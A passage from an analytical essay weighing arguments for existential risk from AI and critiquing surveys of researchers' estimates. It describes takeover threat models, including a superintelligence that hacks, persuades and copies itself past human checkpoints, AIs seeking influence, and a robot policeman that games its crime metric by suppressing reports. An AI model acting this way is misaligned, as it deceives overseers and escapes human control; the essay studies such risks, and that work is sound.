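The last premise is again the weakest. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or dismiss whoever is in charge. The evidence so far is mostly about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI models for ways that relying on them might distort people's beliefs or values. It distinguishes such distortion from Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which is more permanent and concerns the structure of society.

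The best objection comes from Jedlička (2026), who argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes things worse, and show societies sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have organised, fought back and changed how they used new technologies. The objection is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not manage it, because the pressures reinforce one another.

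A simple model shows why the disagreement matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* measures human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Call it *h*, start it at 1, and let people lose 5 per cent of what remains each year. These rates are made up. After fifty years, *h* is about 0.08. Now suppose people also resist, and each year win back 2 per cent of everything they have lost. The decline stops when the yearly gain equals the yearly loss:

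0.02 × (1 − *h*) = 0.05 × *h*, so *h* ≈ 0.29

But people may need influence to win influence back. If the gain is also proportional to *h*, it becomes 0.02 × *h* × (1 − *h*). This is always smaller than the loss of 0.05 × *h*, so influence falls towards zero despite the resistance.

Jedlička is right that leaving out resistance can change the result, though Kulveit and colleagues are also right that the result may be the same with resistance included. This depends mainly on whether people would keep their power to resist after they stopped being economically useful. The right to vote does not legally depend on having a job, but it might still become ineffective if the state no longer needed voters as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

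*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, suggests that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it is too late. It offers a guess that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might govern better.

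A reply, *Also very rough response*, argues that people could lose their influence even if AI systems do what their developers want. It also argues that owning index funds or having the state tax AI would probably not be enough for everyone to keep a fair share of the wealth. The remaining possibility is that people choose to hand control to AI that serves them well. They would not be permanently disempowered if they could take it back, but otherwise they would be relying on having judged the AI correctly the first time.

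Jedlička thinks the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of powerful AI, so he does not conclude that the future is safe. People might keep control of their institutions and still go through years of violent conflict over them.

### Three objections to the whole debate

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics of the claim that AI poses an existential risk mostly wrote in newspapers and blogs, so they turned three popular criticisms into explicit arguments and tested them.

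According to the Distraction Argument, talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. It supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, and focusing companies and politicians on the future. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. ChatGPT's success explains the investment more simply. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs, since, for example, cleaning biased training data may do nothing about existential risk.

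Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Sinha complains that by September 2026 safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public conversation, so the balance may have shifted. However, one of the triggers was the attack on Hugging Face, which was a present harm as well as a warning about future ones. Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded, it would show only that people discuss the risk too much, not how large the risk is.

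According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI becomes dangerous only through human weaknesses such as greed, carelessness and malice. On this view, society already has reason to guard against these weaknesses, so it need not spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If a critic calls that frailty too, every technological harm involves frailty, and the claim no longer helps identify which weaknesses to fix. Identifying them may require studying the extreme scenarios. The argument works better as a case for changing priorities, because misuse, war and power seizure all depend on familiar human failings. Someone who accepts it therefore has a reason to work on those risks instead of AI takeover.

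According to the Checkpoints Argument, people will have many chances to stop. They can decline to build a superintelligence, refuse to give it weapons, keep the economy from becoming fully automated, or switch the machine off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that if an AI tried to wipe people out, they would notice and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though from malicious use of AI.

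Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed, because it could hack, persuade and copy itself. This reply assumes the same huge gap in power as the takeover argument. Their case is stronger for the checkpoint before anyone builds such a system, because developers may not recognise that a model is dangerous, and competition discourages them from stopping. No leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. The checkpoint argument therefore shows only that people could prevent a catastrophe. It fits misuse better, where checkpoints such as DNA screening do not have to work against a superintelligence.

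### The view that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor instead see AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned them around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

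If AI spreads slowly, society has time to adapt, and organisations can test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. For example, a robot that steals paperclips when told to hurry would not be put in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect serious harm, including inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power. They consider these dangers more important than the catastrophic ones, but unlikely to be existential.

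The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool for detecting sepsis, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. The reply also argues that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter most and can adopt AI quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to reorganise a company first. The attack on Hugging Face also counts against their claim that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, because the agents were still being evaluated.

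Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is a good reason to research the risk but a poor reason to give it low priority. Astronomers took the asteroid seriously, and watching it did no harm, whereas people might learn that an AI was misaligned only after it had done great damage.

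Their essay also describes what they regard as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Someone could agree that AI will most likely be a normal technology and still think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The two sides differ most over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, breaks the pattern. The AI Futures Project expects such self-improvement within two to ten years. But it also expects progress to stay continuous while speeding up sharply, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by the two camps in Asterisk. So the absence of a sudden jump would not settle the dispute. Better evidence would be whether faster AI research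 soon leads to equally fast changes outside the companies that do it.

### The arguments side by side

Which argument is strongest depends on the criterion. The misuse argument has the best evidence of great harm and is the easiest to test by experiment. The argument from war requires the fewest new AI capabilities. A successful AI takeover would be the hardest outcome to survive or reverse, but it would also require the largest advance beyond current AI. Gradual disempowerment requires neither malice nor misaligned AI, but the argument for it would be hard to refute quickly, because its supporters can always expect the decline to come later.

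| Argument | Already observed | Capabilities not yet seen | Size of harm | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Strong incentives to build AI agents; misbehaviour in tests; agents attacking real systems | AI that can overpower humanity despite resistance | Existential if it succeeds | Far more capable AI that reliably leaves power alone when it could take it |
| Misuse | AI that designs toxic molecules and helps find flaws in cryptography | AI that gets an unskilled attacker through every practical step, or designs a pathogen able to end civilisation | Mass deaths plausible; existential harm contested | Trials in which AI gives would-be attackers no real help, or defences that keep stopping them |
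| War | Rivalry between states; military contracts for AI | None for a nuclear war; new weapons for a worse one | Up to hundreds of millions of deaths or more; permanent ruin uncertain | Evidence that military AI makes crises easier to calm |
| Power seizure | Data that governments can use for surveillance; AI controlled by a few companies and states | Loyal AI that can replace officials, police and soldiers | Severe oppression; existential only if permanent | Checks on AI that hold when a leader tries to break them |
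| Gradual disempowerment | Growing delegation to AI; competitive pressure to use it | AI that replaces people in most of the economy and government | Loss of influence; existential only if irreversible | Societies where AI does most of the work and ordinary people can still change the rules |

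## Surveys of AI safety researchers

By 2020, researchers had proposed so many threat models that it was hard to tell which ones they found most plausible. In August of that year, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 people, most of them at AI safety and governance organisations, including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a few of them independent. Seventy-five replied. The published summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, explains that most of the newer threat models existed only as blog posts, and that the survey was meant to find out which deserved more work.

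They told respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of these was to be the one that had happened:

1. "Superintelligence": a single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world.
2. Many AIs accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and people lose all influence over the future once these AIs are capable enough.
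3. AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
4. A war between humans, which would not have become a catastrophe without AI.
5. Deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.
6. Any other scenario.

The first three all involve misalignment. The second and third come from Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates the third with a robot policeman ordered to reduce the crime rate, which it does by making crimes harder to report.

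The median estimates for the five named scenarios were close together, between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the named scenarios and 25 per cent for "other", because a few people gave very high answers.

Individual respondents gave much more extreme estimates than these averages suggest. Almost all (96 per cent) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10 per cent or less, and 64 per cent did so for at least three. Yet every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents generally had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

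The high figure for "other" makes it hard to tell which argument the field finds strongest. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up, so outsiders could not have checked the arguments for them.

### Shares of an unknown total

All these figures are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that assume something else has already happened. To get the actual chance of a scenario, one has to multiply:

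chance of the scenario = chance of any AI catastrophe × the scenario's share of that chance

The shares alone therefore don't measure how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe has a one in a million chance can still say that war would be the most likely cause if one happened.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about the total separately. According to Astral Codex Ten, which described results the surveyors had not yet published, the answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent, with a median of about 10. If the respondents at the two extremes had each attributed 12 per cent of their total to war, their estimates of the probability of an AI-related war catastrophe would have differed by a factor of a thousand.

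The median was about 5 per cent for the following 50 years. It was about 25 per cent if effective altruists, longtermists and their allies put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. Respondents therefore seem to have expected their own community's efforts to remove more than half of the risk. They may be right, but people have an obvious interest in believing that their own work is effective.

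The definition of the total was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had anyone built it. The surveyors replied that they had intended to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Another reader objected that the definition mixes the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little, which call for opposite responses. The surveyors thought it reasonable to combine them, because in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by deciding differently about AI.

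### Falling estimates for "Superintelligence"

The result most relevant to motives is that 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This was the scenario most people remembered from Bostrom's book, but the lower estimates do not necessarily mean that most of the field had stopped believing the argument that brought it together.

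The surveyors warned against reading the result this way. Respondents may find a sudden jump in AI abilities no less plausible than before, but have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher gave "Superintelligence" a 6 per cent chance and all other AI catastrophes combined a 4 per cent chance, so that "Superintelligence" made up 60 per cent of the total risk. If she then read about new threat models and raised the others to 14 per cent, its share would fall to 30 per cent, even though she thought it as likely as before.

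The surveyors noted that almost all the alternatives to "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Researchers who joined the field before then had few other threat models to compare it with.

People may also tend to join the field when they are more worried than usual. Someone whose estimate varies between 5 and 15 per cent from year to year is more likely to change career in a year when it is 15, and it will then probably fall even if they learn nothing new. Some respondents may also have misremembered their early estimates, as Fischhoff and Beyth's students did. The 69 per cent is the share of respondents whose estimates fell, so it does not show how far they fell.

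Another selection effect probably works in the opposite direction. Everyone who answered was still working on AI risk in 2020, so the survey missed anyone who had joined because of "Superintelligence", stopped believing its arguments and left the field. If it had included them, the share of respondents who had lowered their estimates would probably have been higher.

Even so, the finding fits the published record, in which Garfinkel, Christiano and others moved away from the sudden jump before 2020. It is modest evidence that people who knew the scenario well had come to find it less convincing relative to the alternatives. It is weaker evidence about why they stayed in the field, since the summary does not show how many of the 69 per cent had joined because of that scenario. For some of them, the decision to work on AI risk may never have depended on it.

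### Did the list produce the answers?

The survey's averages could owe a lot to the options it offered. Someone with no opinion might split the probability evenly among the six options, giving each about 17 per cent and the three misalignment options a total of 50 per cent. The means for the named scenarios were 15 to 18 per cent, and the median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50 per cent.

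Psychologists call this kind of framing effect partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start from an ignorance prior, which gives every listed possibility the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found that estimates were biased towards an even split. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

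The list can be implicit. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives the example of two questions about next week's weather. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day?" brings two possibilities to mind, yes and no, so people's estimates move towards one half. "Which day will be hottest, and how likely is it to be Sunday?" brings seven to mind, so their estimates move towards one seventh.

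Ding and Feldman repeated several earlier experiments of this kind with 603 Americans. Most of the results replicated, though the effects were generally weaker than in the original studies, and a question about share prices showed no effect. In one experiment, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the chance that the candidate would not get the job. They answered 41 per cent on average when the wording suggested two possible outcomes, and 50 per cent when it suggested ten. People who divided the probability evenly among the outcomes would have answered 50 and 90 per cent. The wording therefore moved the average by 9 points, roughly a quarter of the 40-point shift that an even split would have produced.

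A simple formula gives an idea of what this could mean for the 2020 survey. Suppose that people mix an even split with what they really believe:

reported probability = *w* × even split + (1 − *w*) × real belief

Take *w* to be a quarter, as in the job experiment, and consider a researcher who really thinks that misalignment would account for 40 per cent of AI catastrophes. With three misalignment options out of six, the even split is 50 per cent:

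0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 40 = 42.5 per cent

If the surveyors had merged the three into one option, leaving four on the list, the even split would have been 25 per cent:

0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 40 = 36.25 per cent

The difference is about six percentage points whatever the researcher believes. On these assumptions, merging the options would have lowered the median total for misalignment from 50 to about 44 per cent, which would barely change the overall picture of the field.

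The real weight could be larger or smaller. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a mathematical model of how people judge probabilities, predicts a stronger pull towards an even split when people know less or feel less confident. The respondents' median confidence of 2 out of 6 therefore suggests a stronger pull. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* found that the size of the bias among experts also depended on the order of the questions and whether they shared a page. On the other hand, these respondents knew far more about AI risk than the participants in the job experiment knew about the candidate. The surveyors also told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which should have removed some of the least informed guesses.

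The strongest evidence that the list of scenarios does not fully explain the answers is how much individuals differed. If everyone had split the probability evenly across the six scenarios, every answer would have been about 17 per cent. Six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, would produce the same averages, but the typical answer would then lie about 28 percentage points from the average. In the survey, this distance was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. The respondents were therefore somewhere between shared ignorance and total polarisation, which the averages alone could not show.

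If there was a menu effect, it probably hid some of the disagreement by pulling everyone's answers towards the same numbers. If the menu had a weight of one quarter in those answers, the 13-point typical distance for "Superintelligence" would correspond to about 17 points in people's actual beliefs.

The even averages also depend on whom the surveyors invited. Astral Codex Ten reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about AI systems optimising for the wrong thing. Alexander read the difference from the graphs as roughly 15 per cent against 10. Including more policy researchers would have raised the averages for war and misuse a little.

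Giving half the respondents the merged list could measure the menu effect, but a six-point difference would be hard to detect among 75 people who disagree this much.

### Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 20 per cent to the first question and 30 per cent to the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 per cent.

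Bensinger had previously claimed that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a risk much like the one in his first question above 10 per cent. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58 per cent) did. He published the failed prediction alongside the results. An insider had overestimated how many of his colleagues held this view, which is a reason to prefer even a small survey to impressions of what "everyone in the field" thinks.

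The median answer to Bensinger's second question was three times as high as the median in the previous year's survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. The two results are hard to reconcile. The earlier survey asked about AI catastrophes of every kind, including war and misuse, while Bensinger's question covered only misalignment, so the answers to it should have been lower.

The higher estimates in Bensinger's survey are partly explained by who answered. At least five of his respondents worked at MIRI, compared with one in the earlier survey. The MIRI respondents' mean answer to the second question was 80 per cent, but those who named any other employer still averaged 28 per cent, above the earlier survey's mean of 23 per cent for AI catastrophes of every kind. Some respondents also knew that Bensinger himself thought the risk was high, and may have shifted their answers towards his view.

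The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any probability, whereas respondents in 2020 had chosen from a list that started at 0.0001 per cent and had fourteen options below 10 per cent but only two above 90. Bensinger pointed out that such a list makes low answers look normal. The list may therefore have lowered people's estimates of the risk, in addition to any effect on how they divided it among scenarios.

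The wording was also open to interpretation. Bensinger would have counted losing a tenth of the future's potential value as "drastic", while others thought the term meant losing most of it. One respondent answered 50 per cent to the second question but noted that the answer would be more like 15 on a narrower reading, a larger difference than the one between the two surveys' medians.

### The safety leaders of 2026

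The most recent of these surveys took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people answered 70 or more.

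This question did not mention AI, so the figure covers all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even with no present-day humans around. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely, and not necessarily bad.

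| Survey | Answers | What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021, first question | 44 | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | 20% |
| Bensinger, 2021, second question | 44 | Drastic loss of future value because AI does not do what its deployers want | 30% |
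| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The rows cannot show whether researchers became more worried between 2020 and 2026, because no two rows have both the same question and the same kind of sample.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should give each problem more or less of their resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The seizure of power by humans using AI had clearly the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. People who expected AI capable of doing over 90 per cent of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. When respondents picked up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy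 and policy were near the top, and technical safety research came tenth out of 14.

These leaders were judging where extra effort would help most, which is the usefulness sense of "strongest", so their answers don't show that they had stopped believing the takeover argument. Someone can think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still send the next researcher elsewhere because hundreds already work on it. One respondent said that all the problems were extremely important and that the answers mainly reflected which were most neglected. One critic said that attendees also read the question differently, guessing that some wanted everything to grow while others imagined dividing a fixed budget.

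The same critic's more serious complaint was that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, then presented their poll answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers had also given them a reading list that included memos by prominent figures urging more work on AI-enabled power seizure. The critic guessed that the group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups that see the problem differently, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers.

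An organiser accepted that the invitations favoured a certain outlook but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them and would already have had opinions. That is plausible, but it cannot be checked without knowing when each person read which memos. The criticism applies most strongly to the preference for work on power seizure, because the memos argued for that work. The 25 per cent median has a different weakness, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom become leaders in preventing it.

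### Questions that would reveal motives

None of these surveys measures motives directly. They record what researchers believe about probabilities and priorities, but a researcher can sincerely hold a belief without being motivated by it. The funder's 2020 and 2023 surveys came closer, but their published results do not show which argument motivated respondents.

A survey of motives could include questions like these:

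- What made you start working on AI risk? If an argument played a part, state it in a sentence or two.
- Would you have taken the job if you had found that argument unconvincing but everything else, including the pay and the colleagues, had been the same?
- Which threat model is your current project meant to make less likely, and by what steps?
- Suppose you learned tomorrow that this threat model was impossible. Would you change your project, leave the field or carry on?
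- What have you changed your mind about since you joined, and did your work change as a result?

Surveyors should ask the first question before showing any list of threat models, so that the list cannot suggest the answer. The other questions ask people to predict their own behaviour or explain it afterwards, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers show how inaccurate such answers can be. It would help to ask people these questions when they apply for their first job or fellowship in the field, and again every year or two, even if they have left. If someone named a sudden takeover as a crux in 2027, dropped the idea in 2029 and was still on the same project in 2031, that would be good evidence that something else was keeping them there.

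People who heard the same arguments and chose other work should answer matching questions. They may have found a flaw in the reasoning or had a better job offer, and a survey of only those who joined the field can't show which.

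## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters at large

Two large surveys asked AI researchers, most of whom do not work on safety, about the risks of AI. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something comparable, at 5 per cent or more. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

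*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the UCL result as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, uses its results to rebut the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Both results can be true, because AI Impacts respondents estimated a probability, while UCL respondents named their top worry.

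### A probability and a top worry

Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, but all worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction would be 5 per cent, but none of them would name extinction if asked what worried them most.

The UCL survey shows how large this gap can be. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 per cent of respondents ticked misinformation and fake news on a closed question, where they could choose as many harms as they liked from a fixed list. On the open question, where people wrote their own answer, 8.8 per cent named misinformation. The list probably prompted some of the ticks, through the same menu effect as in the surveys of safety researchers, but this can hardly explain a ninefold difference. Leaving a harm out of an open answer is therefore poor evidence that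 someone is unconcerned about it, so the 3.4 per cent figure for existential risk does not show that the other 97 per cent dismissed it.

AI Impacts' respondents also had other priorities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports how much concern respondents thought eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For two other scenarios the figure was 73 per cent: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Neither of the two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals made the top five. A majority (54 per cent) said that AI doing what people ask for instead of what they want was a very important problem or among the most important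 in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes spending a summer reading and categorising them by hand. Alignment and control (4.0 per cent) and disempowerment (1.0 per cent) were separate categories, whereas AI Impacts had asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. The three UCL categories total at most 8.4 per cent, since one answer could fall into several, and that is close to the figure for misinformation. Some of the alignment answers may have concerned ordinary decisions, so the true figure for catastrophic worries about AI control is probably lower.

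Other threat models may fall under broad categories in the list. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6 per cent, but Karanam notes that few respondents described a specific misuse. A researcher who feared an engineered pandemic and one who feared phone scams could both have written "bad actors".

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Some of the evidence supports this, such as the finding that only 9 per cent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and these researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their top worry (5 per cent against 1). Researchers' top worries show what is on their minds, but don't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

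### What the wording changed

AI Impacts asked four questions about extreme outcomes. Every respondent got the first question in the table below and one of the other three, chosen at random. In those three, "similar outcome" means permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming AI that outdoes people at every task | 5% | 38% |
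| AI advances cause extinction or a similar outcome | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or a similar outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or a similar outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row is odd because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. The 2022 survey produced the same pattern, so chance is a less likely explanation.

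The doubled median also exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half the respondents say 10 or above. Here that share rose by only four points.

Wording mattered much more for questions about timing. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The task date also depended on the form of the question. The implied wait was 34 years when respondents estimated the chance of success by certain years, but 17 years when they named the year for a given chance.

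Grace and colleagues mention an even larger effect in a 2022 study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and others. College graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) replies that she knows of only one case of this, and that someone who means 0.0001 per cent but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is a good answer to the charge that respondents meant something tiny and wrote it down badly, but it works less well if they had no settled number in mind and took a plausible one from the question's format.

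All these figures are from 2023. Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024 and in October 2025 described its results as "coming soon". The AI Impacts blog had not published them by January 2026.

### Objections from inside the field

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from AI researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to take its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He thought many of the questions had an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. He said that almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

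His objection applies to the first row of the table, where the wording includes the assumption that such machines will exist. A researcher who thought they had a 20 per cent chance of ever existing, and a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster if they did, should answer 5 per cent there and 1 per cent to a question without the assumption. But the other three wordings don't include it, and their medians are no lower. Either respondents took the machines' existence for granted, or they did not adjust for the difference in wording.

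Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present problems. He is right that most of the wordings are vague, which limits what the answers can contribute to a debate about arguments. Respondents who answered 10 per cent may have been thinking of a takeover, an engineered plague, or nothing specific.

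Grace replied in the article that the different concerns together give reason for care, and that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously. Her later *FAQ* adds that half the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. She also concedes there that many respondents may have been thinking of something short of literal extinction, so headlines about a "5 per cent risk of extinction" can mislead.

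Critics also pointed to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which fund work on AI risk. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the funding went to paying respondents $50 each to reduce bias. She had also written one of the longer lists of counterarguments to the case for AI risk. Unconscious bias could still have influenced the choice of questions, but anyone can read them and judge. The same is true of the survey by the UCL team, who began it critical of how much attention existential risk receives.

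### Who replies

About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. A low response rate can badly skew a survey's results, but only if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of a population of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI. The worried are keener to talk about it, so 15 per cent of them reply, against 8 per cent of the rest:

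300 × 0.15 = 45 worried replies

700 × 0.08 = 56 other replies

45 / (45 + 56) ≈ 45 per cent

The survey puts the share of people who are worried at 45 per cent when the true share is 30 per cent, even though every respondent answered honestly. Inviting ten times as many people would not reduce this error, because the two groups would still reply at different rates.

Surveyors can check for or reduce self-selection in several ways. They can hide the topic until people have agreed to take part, and AI Impacts' invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". They can see whether people leave when the sensitive questions appear, and 95 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents finished. They can also look up non-respondents, as Grace and colleagues did when they compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women, people in industry and researchers with at least 1,000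 citations were under-represented. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face had guessed in the Scientific American article that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she did. She was right, but it seems to have made little difference to the results. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents.

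Such comparisons cannot detect a difference in opinion between two people of the same age, sex and seniority. Grace's best evidence on such differences comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong concern about extinction, and their median was also 5 per cent.

A more direct check, which Grace suggests as an improvement, would be to pay a random sample of non-respondents enough to get them to reply. In the invented example, 255 of the 899 non-respondents (28 per cent) are worried. A follow-up that reached most of its sample would find roughly this figure and reveal the problem.

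If researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be 50 per cent instead of 58, so a modest bias could remove the majority. For their true share to be only 10 per cent, they would have to be about twelve times as likely to reply. With an overall response rate of 15 per cent, that would mean 87 per cent of them replied but only 7 per cent of the rest did, which is hard to believe. The claim that a substantial minority of AI researchers see a real chance of disaster is therefore much safer than the claim that most do.

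The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. It invited 99,516 authors without offering payment, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents were probably not fully representative. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4 per cent. Only 4,260 questionnaires entered the analysis, after the team excluded those without a "yes" on the consent form. Counted in the same way, AI Impacts' response rate was two to three times as high. Even so, non-response bias would have to be extreme to turn 3.4 per cent into something close to a majority.

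### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

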